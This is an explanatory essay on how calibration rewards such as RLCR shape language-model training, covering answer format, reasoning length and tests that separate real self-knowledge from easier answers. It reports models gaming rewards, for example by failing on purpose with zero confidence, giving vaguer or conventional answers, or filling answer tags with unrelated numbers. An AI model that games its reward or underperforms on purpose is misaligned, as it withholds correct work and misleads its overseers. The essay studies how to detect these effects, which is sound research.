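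Answering with bare numbers also helps the reader, because the model's stated confidence is then much closer to the chance that the answer is true. For answers that are true 80 per cent of the time, a calibrated model that writes sentences has to state a confidence of 0.68, because its confidence must account for the grader's misreadings. With bare numbers it states 0.78.

### Tidying an answer and changing it

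Shortening "The treaty dates from 1923" to "1923" removes nothing the reader needs, but shortening "5 miles" to "5" may hide a mistake. If the correct distance is 5 kilometres and the answer key contains only the number, the grader accepts "5" even though the model meant miles, because the shorter answer makes a weaker claim that leaves out the wrong unit.

A number given in reply to "Who directed this film?" has almost no chance of being correct, so neither the correctness-only reward nor RLCR favours it over a sensible guess. If a model trained with either reward does reply with a number, the more likely cause is a habit formed on other questions.

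### Numbers in the answer tags

Damani and colleagues found such a habit in a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with RLCR on 15,000 mathematics problems. Its analyses of its own uncertainty were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution. They therefore trained a second version with a short warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each of the original model's solutions to 500 problems, then trained the model to imitate the results.

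The warmed-up model did well on mathematics, with 72.2 per cent of answers right and the lowest calibration error of the models compared. On five sets of other questions, however, it got only 43.8 per cent right, against 47.8 per cent for the original model, 50.9 per cent for the RLCR model without the warm-up, and 52.5 per cent for a model trained only for correctness.

The researchers read the responses and saw that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put a seemingly random number between the answer tags. They changed the prompt to tell the model not to put numbers there on questions unrelated to mathematics. Accuracy on those questions rose to 49.8 per cent, while accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, at 72.5 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from how the model filled in its answer rather than from lost knowledge.

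The habit may have come from the training problems. They all had numerical answers, so only numbers earned the correctness reward. A model could learn "put a number here" as easily as "put the answer here", since both rules worked throughout training. The researchers suspect that long training on mathematics biased how the model writes its final answer, and they suggest more varied training questions as one remedy.

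This case shows a learned format habit, but it doesn't show that the calibration term caused it. The RLCR model without the warm-up was trained with the same reward on the same problems, and the researchers say that only the warmed-up model had the abnormality. They did not report results for a model that had the warm-up and was then trained only for correctness, so the calibration term might still have contributed together with the warm-up.

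The RLCR reward would have discouraged the habit outside mathematics. With an accuracy of 43.8 per cent and a Brier score of 0.24, the average reward would have been about 0.20, compared with about 0.25 after the added instruction. The Brier score alone was slightly better with the habit (0.24 against 0.25), perhaps because an unrelated number is easy to recognise as wrong, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

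### Rewards and penalties for format

Most such training also rewards the format directly. Damani and colleagues rewarded outputs that included all the required tags in the right order, and gave this format reward the same weight as the calibration reward. The format reward doesn't depend on what the tags contain, so an unrelated number between the answer tags would still earn it in full.

Tan and colleagues gave their smallest Qwen model 0.5 points for an answer of at most 1,000 characters, 0.5 for following the whole format, 1 for a valid confidence and 0.1 for each tag that appeared exactly once. The model could therefore earn more than 2 points for format but at most 1 for being right. With Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, they needed a format reward of 5 to reduce the risk that training would collapse.

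Even a large format reward mostly matters early in training. Once all the responses to a question follow the format, they all get the same bonus, so it no longer favours any of them.

The treatment of unreadable answers matters more for the calibration term. In the runs that used JSON, Tan and colleagues counted answers they couldn't read as wrong and assigned them a confidence of 100, whatever confidence the model had stated. Under the correctness-only reward, such an answer earns 0, like any other wrong answer. Under RLCR it earns −0.99, and under the Brier-log hybrid, which penalises overconfidence more heavily, it earns −4.3. These figures exclude the format reward. If 2 per cent of bare numbers and 15 per cent of sentences were unreadable, this rule would raise the bare number's advantage in the earlier example from 0.15 to 0.21 under RLCR, but leave it at 0.10 under the correctness-only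 reward.

In these runs, the calibration-augmented rewards penalised unreliable formats more, but this came from the researchers' rule for missing answers and confidences. Giving every unreadable response a reward of 0, for example, would have removed the extra penalty.

Tan and colleagues also attribute the one exception to their ranking of rewards, Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, to invalid formatting, which affected accuracy and, through it, calibration. For example, if a model states 80 per cent confidence in answers that are correct 80 per cent of the time, but the grader can't read a tenth of them, only 72 per cent count as correct and the model looks overconfident by 8 percentage points.

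To limit such losses, the researchers repaired broken JSON automatically and, when testing a model, asked it again for an answer and a confidence if the first output was invalid. They wanted to measure whether the model could do the task, not follow the format. Even so, the DeepMath runs are a poor test of how the different rewards affect confidence, because rewards that penalised overconfidence more also penalised unreadable answers more.

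### One format without any calibration term

Reinforcement learning can make a model settle on a single format even when the model states no confidence. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly which formats each model had seen. Their training text included three large sets of solved mathematics problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on school-level word problems by reinforcement learning, with the correctness-only reward.

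A 150-million-parameter model already trained on all three sets mixed the formats at first. Within its first pass through the training problems, it came to write almost only TinyGSM-style programs, and its accuracy rose most over the same period. Towards the end of training, however, it became slightly less likely to get at least one right answer in 64 attempts, which suggests that it had lost some useful variety.

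Models usually settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, but not always. One model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the more accurate TinyGSM style, then switched to TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training text, the model started with a similar mixture but settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate. A model with a billion parameters settled on prose, although prose was its rarest format at first and TinyGSM was more accurate. It still ended up more accurate than the smaller model trained on the same text.

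Training also made small details more uniform. A model that had seen only TinyGSM at first used two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its programs, but came to use only one. The choice doesn't affect a program's result, so a uniform style doesn't show that the reward favoured it.

These formats are more like different methods than different wordings of one answer, such as "1923" and "The treaty dates from 1923". Writing a program can change the answer itself, and some methods may be much easier than others for small models. The experiments therefore don't measure how strongly training favours an answer that is merely easier to read. They do show that a model trained with RLCR could settle on one format for reasons unrelated to calibration. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some of the other formats, but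 Damani and colleagues used no such penalty.

### Isolating the calibration term

The published comparison between RLCR and correctness-only training doesn't isolate the reward's effect on format, because Damani and colleagues instructed the correctness-only model to give two tagged parts and the RLCR model to give four. Tan and colleagues compared many rewards under more similar conditions, but their rule for unreadable answers made the penalty for bad formatting depend on the reward.

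A controlled test would start both kinds of training from the same model, ask for a confidence in both, and use the same format reward and treatment of unreadable responses. The model would be free to answer with a number or a sentence. In half of the runs, the grader would read both forms equally well, and in the other half it would reject 15 per cent of correct sentences at random. The test would need several runs of each kind, because Zhao and colleagues found that a change in the original training text could reverse which format won.

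If the calculation above is right, both rewards should move the model towards numbers under the unreliable grader. RLCR should do so faster than the correctness-only reward on questions the model usually gets right, and more slowly on those it usually gets wrong. If RLCR also produced more numbers under the reliable grader, the calibration term would be affecting format in a way that readability doesn't explain.

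Testing the number-in-tags case would require only one more model, trained with the same warm-up and mathematics problems as Damani and colleagues' model but with the correctness-only reward. If this model also wrote unrelated numbers in reply to other questions, the habit would not require the calibration term.

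## Shorter reasoning

Most models reason before they answer, and training can change how long they reason. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a solution has 10 independent steps, each with a 0.98 chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.82. With 40 steps it is 0.45, close to 0.5, where a calibrated model's expected Brier penalty is highest. A model trained with a calibration reward might therefore learn to stop early, while its correctness is still easy to predict.

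But not every extra step adds a chance to go wrong, because some steps check earlier ones and can correct a mistake or reveal that there probably is one.

### What a check earns

Suppose a model answers a set of questions quickly and gets 60 per cent right, with no indication of which ones. It then checks each answer. Half pass the check and have a 0.9 chance of being right, while the other half fail and have a 0.3 chance. If the model keeps all its answers, its accuracy stays at 60 per cent. If it reworks the ones that failed and raises their chance of being right to 0.5, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent.

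Under RLCR, the reward for this depends on when the model states its confidence. If it does so after the check, it can give each answer its own confidence, but if it does so before any reasoning, it can only state the average.

| What the model does | Correctness only | RLCR, confidence last | RLCR, confidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Checks, changes nothing | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
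| Checks and reworks | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The correctness-only reward rewards checking an answer only if the model acts on the result. RLCR also rewards finding out which answers are doubtful, but only if the model states its confidence last. If it states its confidence first, checking can increase the reward only by improving accuracy.

Stating the confidence first also changes the reward for the work that follows. After the model states q, its expected reward is 2qp − q², where p is its probability of answering correctly. Raising p by 0.1 therefore adds 0.18 to the expected reward if q is 0.9, but only 0.04 if q is 0.2. A low forecast could be partly self-fulfilling, because it leaves little reward for careful work. If the Brier term had twice the weight, a right answer would receive less reward than a wrong one after any forecast below 0.25.

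In RLCR, the model gives its answer, then analyzes its uncertainty, and states its confidence last. A reward for correctness alone would not reward this analysis, because it comes too late to change the answer.

### When stopping early pays

RLCR can still favour shorter reasoning when further reasoning adds little accuracy and makes the stated confidence less accurate. Suppose a model that stops early is right 60 per cent of the time and states a confidence of exactly 0.6. Its expected reward is 0.36. If it reasons further, it is right 62 per cent of the time but its stated confidence is off by 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.62² − 0.2² = 0.344. The correctness-only reward would favour the longer reasoning.

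As in the choice between two answers, only a large misjudgement reverses the ranking. Here, the model's confidence after the longer reasoning has to be off by more than 0.156.

Training also tends to remove such errors. If long reasoning always makes the model overconfident by 0.2, the model can keep reasoning at length, state a confidence of 0.62 and earn 0.384, more than it gets for stopping early. The incentive to stop early lasts only if the error is too irregular for the model to correct, or if training shortens the reasoning before it corrects the confidence.

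### Output length under RLCR

In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, outputs grew gradually longer during RLCR training, which the researchers connect with better reasoning about uncertainty. They then tested the RLCR model and the correctness-only model without further training, each with and without a request for an analysis. The table gives the average output length in tokens (words or parts of words).

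| Model and prompt | Tokens, HotpotQA | Accuracy | Brier score | Tokens, six other datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 300 | 56.2% |
| RLCR, no analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.23 | 179 | 56.5% |
| Correctness only, analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.35 | 221 | 52.6% |
| Correctness only, no analysis | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 142 | 53.9% |

There is no sign that the calibration term shortened the reasoning. The RLCR model wrote more than the correctness-only model in every comparison. Without the analysis, the difference on HotpotQA was 21 tokens, some of which were probably the confidence and its tags.

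The analysis was worth including. It added 136 tokens on HotpotQA and raised accuracy minus Brier score from 0.39 to 0.41, almost entirely through better confidence estimates. Averaging the confidences from several analyses of the same answer improved calibration only modestly, so still more analysis would probably add little.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained separate models to predict whether an answer was right, some on RLCR outputs with the analysis and others on correctness-only outputs without it. Predictors with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analysis. Those with seven billion did about equally well with or without it, so the solution alone seems to contain most of the useful information for a model able to extract it.

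These results come from short tasks, where outputs of about 100 tokens leave little to cut. The prompt also called for an analysis, and the format reward required one, so all the added length may have come after the answer. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens could behave differently.

Damani and colleagues saw very short outputs under the calibration-only reward because the model learned to fail deliberately, giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

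### Why wrong answers take longer

Reasoning models tend to write more when they are wrong. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning length alone separates right answers from wrong ones, using six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 and ten datasets. On average, length came within two or three percentage points of the AUROC of stated confidence. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models.

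Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that reasoning less would make a model more accurate.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing solutions that follow the same plan at different lengths. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25). With the plan held fixed, this relationship almost disappeared. For reasoning models on MATH-500, the difference in accuracy was half a percentage point. When extra length did help, it was usually because the model used it for checking, such as substituting a result back into the problem. A model can therefore cut wordy explanations with little loss of accuracy, but cutting checks may make it less accurate and less able to detect its own mistakes.

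Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Devic and colleagues report that length remained informative after they adjusted for difficulty. They also adjusted for a known bias in GRPO, whose standard version spreads the penalty for a wrong response over all its tokens and so penalises each token less when the response is long. They attribute much of the signal to "forking tokens", such as "maybe" and "wait", after which the reasoning could go in very different directions. A response with many of them is usually longer and more often wrong.

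Devic and colleagues found this signal only after models were trained to reason, but the later paper *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports almost the same average AUROC on MATH-500 for reasoning models (0.872) and others (0.878). According to the paper, the signal doesn't depend on such training and only requires a task that produces answers of sufficiently varied length. Carrying the signal over to a different set of questions lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.22, so a model that learned to report lower confidence in its long mathematics answers might report the wrong confidence in long answers in other subjects.

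Length is also an unreliable signal for single answers. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test, but the lengths of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, so stopping at a fixed length would also cut off many right answers.

A model trained with RLCR would do better to use this information to lower its stated confidence after long, hesitant reasoning than to stop early. This could increase its reward without reducing its accuracy, because stated confidence and length carry partly different information about correctness.

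Even a direct reward for brevity doesn't reliably shorten reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with such a reward. The model's reasoning first became shorter with no loss of correctness, but then grew longer again, mainly in wrong answers.

### Confidence as reasoning continues

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how cutting reasoning short affects confidence. They stopped models before reasoning began and at ten evenly spaced points during it, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions on which reasoning barely changes accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they reasoned for longer.

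In a second experiment, the researchers edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4.1 to remove alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, and then asked the model again. The table also shows accuracy minus Brier score, the average reward the model would have received under RLCR.

| Reasoning | TriviaQA: accuracy | RLCR reward | NonambigQA: accuracy | RLCR reward |
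|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.57 | 49.1% | 0.25 |
| Supporting steps only | 73.1% | 0.55 | 50.0% | 0.18 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.49 | 45.7% | 0.09 |

The correctness-only reward would slightly favour the edited reasoning over the complete version, though the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. RLCR would favour the complete version on both datasets. Its calibration term therefore gives a model an incentive to keep exploring alternatives that don't improve its answers.

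That reason may weaken during training. On NonambigQA, removing the alternatives raised the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.34 but lowered AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.73, so most of the lost reward came from general overconfidence. A model could correct this by stating lower confidence after the shorter reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues also showed ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked them to reason the same way. On NonambigQA, this lowered EXAONE-3.5-32B's accuracy from 51.9 to 50.0 per cent but would have raised its RLCR reward from 0.19 to 0.22. Qwen2.5-32B lost three percentage points of accuracy, and its RLCR reward would have stayed at 0.19. So if RLCR traded accuracy for predictability here, it would do so by favouring more exploratory reasoning.

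Some of their other results are less favourable to long reasoning. Without such examples, the ordinary models had their best Brier scores on NonambigQA before they had done any reasoning. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models became more overconfident as effort increased, especially on questions they got wrong.

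Selection could partly explain the rise in confidence on wrong answers. Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong, five with a confidence of 0.5 and five with 0.9. If more reasoning corrects the five doubtful answers, average confidence in the remaining wrong ones rises from 0.7 to 0.9, although the model has become no more confident in any of them. But this can't explain a rise in overconfidence across all questions, so the disagreement with Yoon and colleagues remains. Stopping a model partway through its reasoning also differs from asking it for less effort from the start.

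Mei and colleagues then gave a model the finished reasoning and asked only for a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The analysis in RLCR has a similar purpose, but training can reward the analyses that improve the confidence estimate.

A model may have the most to gain from stopping early when its reasoning is very long. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that when models reasoned longer on difficult science questions, they were less accurate and stated lower confidence, so they partly allowed for the greater risk of error. Beyond 10,000 tokens, calibration error rose modestly in small models but stayed low in DeepSeek-R1. A small model that has already written that much might earn more reward under RLCR by stopping, if further tokens would add almost no accuracy. RLCR's training runs never reached such lengths,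 because Damani and colleagues limited outputs to 1,536 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,096 in mathematics.

### Rewarding certainty

Rewarding a model for its own certainty creates a much stronger incentive to shorten its reasoning. One measure of certainty is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. Like a majority vote, a reward for low entropy needs no answer key.

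An entropy penalty's effect on length depends on whether it applies to the total entropy of a response or the average per token. If a 100-token response averages 0.3 per token and a 400-token response averages 0.2, their totals are 30 and 80. A penalty on the total therefore favours the short response, while a penalty on the average favours the long one. Under the second penalty, a model could lower its average further by padding its reasoning with predictable text.

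Both versions penalise forking tokens, because those have high entropy by definition. A model that stops writing "wait" and "maybe" may also stop considering alternatives. The result would resemble the edited reasoning in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, with similar accuracy and more overconfidence. RLCR would penalise that overconfidence whenever the answer was wrong, but a certainty reward encourages it whether or not the answer is right.

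Rewarding certainty measured only in the final answer could also favour reasoning that settles on an answer early and repeats it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that reasoning raises the probability of the answer's tokens because the model has already committed to that answer. Damani and colleagues saw the same effect on HotpotQA, where using these probabilities as confidence gave a calibration error of 0.36.

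Certainty rewards therefore give a model reasons, absent in RLCR, to shorten or simplify its reasoning. If a model trained with one of them starts to reason less, that isn't evidence that a calibration term checked against an answer key would have the same effect.

### Confidence in the reasoning itself

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extend RLCR by asking for two confidences after the answer, one in the answer (q) and one in the reasoning (r). The reward is

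- 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − r)² for a right answer, and
- −q² − 0.15r² for a wrong one.

The first line is RLCR's reward minus a penalty for disagreement between the two confidences. The second adds a penalty for trusting reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

The grader marks only the answer, so this reward doesn't depend directly on whether the reasoning was sound. In effect, r is a second, more cautious confidence in the answer. If the success probability p is 0.5, the expected reward is highest at q = 0.47 and r = 0.34, so the method trains the model to be slightly underconfident. When q and r are chosen to maximize it, the expected reward rises with p, and rises faster as p grows. Like RLCR, the method therefore rewards checks that reveal which answers are doubtful, and it gives the model no reason to fail on purpose.

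Lee and Lee trained several models on mathematics problems. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B and for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward | Qwen: accuracy | Calibration error | Llama: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.25 |

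The gain in accuracy over RLCR on the Qwen model is uncertain. Three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems but count as much as the others, so three more right answers on the smallest tests would account for nearly all of the gain. With other weights for the two penalties, accuracy varied between 54.1 and 57.6 per cent with no clear trend.

Much of the improvement in calibration also didn't come from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the Qwen model's confidences among its answers, the calibration error on the mathematics tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.25. As judged by a language model, RL-ARC did produce the largest drop in right answers with faulty reasoning, though the researchers warn that such judges make mistakes.

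The Llama results are the most relevant to reasoning length, because the model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and such models usually reason at length. RLCR lowered this model's accuracy in mathematics by 7.4 percentage points, compared with one point or less in Damani and colleagues' main experiments. The model may have learned to stop reasoning early. It may also have run out of tokens, since the reasoning and the analysis shared a limit of 4,096, although RL-ARC also required an analysis and lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Counting the tokens before the answer under each reward would help distinguish these explanations.

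## Telling better self-knowledge from easier answers

Counting tokens can show whether a model has begun to reason less, but the usual calibration figures can't show why its confidence has become more accurate.

Suppose model A names the year of each treaty in a test, gets 60 per cent right and always states a confidence of 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.24. Model B names only the decade, gets 90 per cent right under a lenient grader and always states 0.9, so its Brier score is 0.09. Both have perfect calibration but no discrimination (an AUROC of 0.5). Model B scores better only because its answers are easier to get right.

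### The parts of a Brier score

To see where an improvement comes from, sort a model's answers by stated confidence. If a share *a* of the answers with confidence q are right, their average squared error is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = (q − a)² + a(1 − a).

Averaging over all confidence levels gives

Brier score = average of (q − a)² − variance of a + A(1 − A),

where A is the model's overall accuracy. The average of (q − a)² is the calibration error, here in squared form. The variance of a measures discrimination, since it is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. A(1 − A) is the spread of outcomes, which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. For models A and B, the spread is the whole score.

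If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a city, the spread is 0.21 for everyone who forecasts there, so two forecasters' scores can differ only through calibration and discrimination. But a language model affects its own spread through the answers it writes, and we can infer little about why the spread changed from whether it rose or fell. Learning more history could raise accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent and lower the spread exactly as much as answering with decades instead of years does, while learning that raised accuracy from 20 to 50 per cent would increase the spread from 0.16 to 0.25.

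Setting the spread aside doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also improve its discrimination by changing its answers. If model A writes gibberish for a random half of the questions and gives those answers a confidence of 0, its accuracy drops to 30 per cent, but its Brier score improves to 0.12 and its AUROC rises to 0.86. Its confidence scores still don't distinguish right from wrong among its sensible answers.

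Something similar happened with the warmed-up mathematics model that put unrelated numbers in its answer tags. When Damani and colleagues added the instruction that curbed this behaviour, accuracy on other subjects rose but both confidence measures worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.62 and calibration error rising from 0.18 to 0.21.

Ma and colleagues point out that calibration error can also fall merely because accuracy rises, as it did on HotpotQA under the correctness-only reward. They therefore add a version that counts only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy. But this version falls just as fast as the ordinary error when a model always claims certainty. Some of the values they published for it are larger than the ordinary calibration error, which is impossible under their definition.

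### A test for each route

The answers themselves are more informative, because each way of making correctness predictable should leave its own trace.

| Route | What to measure | Sign of easier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failing on purpose or declining | Accuracy by difficulty | Losses concentrated on hard questions, with confidence near 0 |
| Conventional answers | Answers to questions whose popular answer is wrong | More matches with the popular answer |
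| Weaker claims | Level of detail, under a grader that accepts any true answer | More decades, fewer days |
| Convenient format | Share of answers in each format | A shift to the format the grader reads best |
| Shorter reasoning | Tokens before the answer, by difficulty | Fewer tokens and fewer checks |

As in the controlled test for format, the model trained with a calibration term should be compared with one trained only for correctness, on the same prompts and also asked for a confidence. If the share of popular answers rises from 40 to 55 per cent under correctness-only training and to 57 per cent with a calibration term, the calibration term accounts for at most two points, and it would take several training runs to show that this difference isn't due to chance.

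To test for conventional answers, researchers need an answer key without the popular mistakes. They could find the popular answer to each question by asking people, or by taking the most frequent answer from many unrelated models, and keep the questions where it differs from a carefully checked key. To test for vagueness, they need to tell whether the model is being cautious or doesn't know the specifics. They could ask for the exact date after the model has given the decade. If it names the day correctly as often as the model rewarded only for correctness, it has lost no knowledge and is only claiming less.

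Tan and colleagues ran the test by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where questions are harder when a relevant paragraph is missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
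| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the reward that used twice the Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. RLCR shows little or none of this pattern. Its accuracy on hard questions is within the range for the seven safe rewards with a confidence term, 19.2 to 21.1 per cent.

The test works only if the questions are hard enough. When Tan and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with all its paragraphs, accuracy was 64.7 per cent with the log-loss reward and 65.7 per cent with the correctness-only reward, so the damage almost disappeared. This matters for a similar experiment by Damani and colleagues, who replaced the Brier score in RLCR with log loss and saw no sign that the model was failing on purpose. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for RLCR. But their main HotpotQA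 test keeps both relevant paragraphs for every question, and a model has least to gain from giving up when it has both.

### One judge for both sets of answers

These tests can find only the routes researchers think to look for. A more general test uses an outside predictor, a separate model that estimates whether an answer is right. Researchers would train it, freeze it, and apply it to the answers of both the correctness-only model and the calibration-trained model.

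Suppose the outside predictor's Brier score is 0.22 on answers from the model trained only for correctness. If it is also 0.22 on answers from the model trained with a calibration reward, while the Brier score of the model's own confidence has improved from 0.37 to 0.21, then the model has become better at judging its answers or at reporting its judgement. If the outside predictor's score also improves, for example to 0.12, then the correctness of the answers has become easier for anyone to predict.

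The predictor should see only the question and the final answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained to predict whether answers were right did better with the full response than with the chosen option alone, because the wording also carries information. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" suggests more doubt than "4". An RLCR response includes an analysis of the model's uncertainty, which would help the predictor even if the answers hadn't changed.

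Damani and colleagues came close to running this test. Their seven-billion-parameter predictors did about equally well on RLCR and correctness-only outputs. If RLCR had made the answers much easier to predict, the predictor for RLCR outputs should have done better, especially as its input also included the analysis. The comparison isn't exact, because each model's outputs had their own predictor, but it is still the most direct evidence that RLCR left answers to the adapted HotpotQA questions about as hard to judge as before.

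Researchers can also ask both models for their confidence in a third model's answers, so that the answers stay the same and only the model rating them changes. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with LoVeC, and the confidence ratings improved about as much on another model's texts as on the models' own.

### Whether an outsider can know as much

An outside predictor could lack information available only to the model that wrote the answer, such as whether the model recalled a name or made it up. The model might then favour answers that only it can judge well, and the outside predictor would not detect this.

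Xiao and colleagues found little sign of such private knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, were right. Given the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. Given only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2 per cent accuracy.

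The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that always expected success would have done about as well as either of the two compared.

The practical result is more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the answers of eight models and compared it with predictors trained on a single model's answers. On answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight, the general predictor reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.85 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers, though the general predictor had eight times as many training examples. On TriviaQA, which was not in its training data, it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a single-model predictor did, but its calibration error was 0.105. Adjusting its confidence scale with 5 per cent of the new data reduced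 that error to 0.031.

A separate predictor therefore seems to have little disadvantage compared with the model that wrote the answer. It also has an advantage as a training signal or a safeguard, because if the reward for the answer never depends on the predictor, the answering model isn't rewarded for being predictable. The general predictor would also suit the outside test, since the same frozen copy can assess models it wasn't trained on.

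In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used internal activations recorded after a model had read the question but before it answered. Some used the activations of the model being predicted, and others used those of another model. On complete test sets, the outside probes mostly predicted success as well as the model's own probes. But the three models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems, so a probe that detected one model's success would usually predict another's.

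The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5 per cent, but they gave no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that a model has some private information about whether it has retrieved a fact.

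Wider research on self-knowledge is similarly divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than the model's own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). Asking what capable AI agents in general would do worked just as well as asking a model about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. Neither result directly concerns whether answers are correct.

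The findings of Ashuach and colleagues suggest running the outside-predictor test separately on factual questions where models disagree. If RLCR teaches a model to use private signals, the model's own confidence should predict its correctness on those questions better than the outside predictor does. In mathematics, where they found no such signals, the outside predictor should do almost as well as the model's own confidence.

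### Confidence that can't affect the answer

Training can also target the confidence score separately from the answer. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for calibration, applying this reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. The answers stayed almost as accurate as before, but when the same reward was applied to the entire response, the model learned to give wrong answers.

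They also trained separate classifiers with seven billion parameters to judge the correctness-only model's solutions. The table compares these methods on HotpotQA. Its last column is the Brier score minus the variance of the outcomes, which equals calibration error minus discrimination. Lower is better, and a method that always gave the model's average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Brier minus spread |
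|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Correctness-only model, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Analysis and confidence trained alone | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | −0.03 |

The accuracies are so similar that the spread hardly differs between the rows. RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA therefore didn't come from the change that separates model A from model B.

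The model with separately trained confidence did no better than if it had stated 0.62 every time. Information about correctness was present before any calibration reward, but the separate confidence training did not use it. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66 on the correctness-only model's answers, and the average probability that the model gave to its own answer tokens reached 0.72, higher than RLCR. These results count against the explanation that the first result alone might suggest, that RLCR can discriminate only because it also shapes the answers. In mathematics, the classifiers reached 0.78 on correctness-only answers, compared with 0.67 for plain RLCR and 0.78 for the version with a warm-up.

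Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point. Earlier training may have left its outputs too uniform for further reinforcement learning to explore different confidence levels. The experiment thus changed both the starting model and the tokens that the calibration reward could affect.

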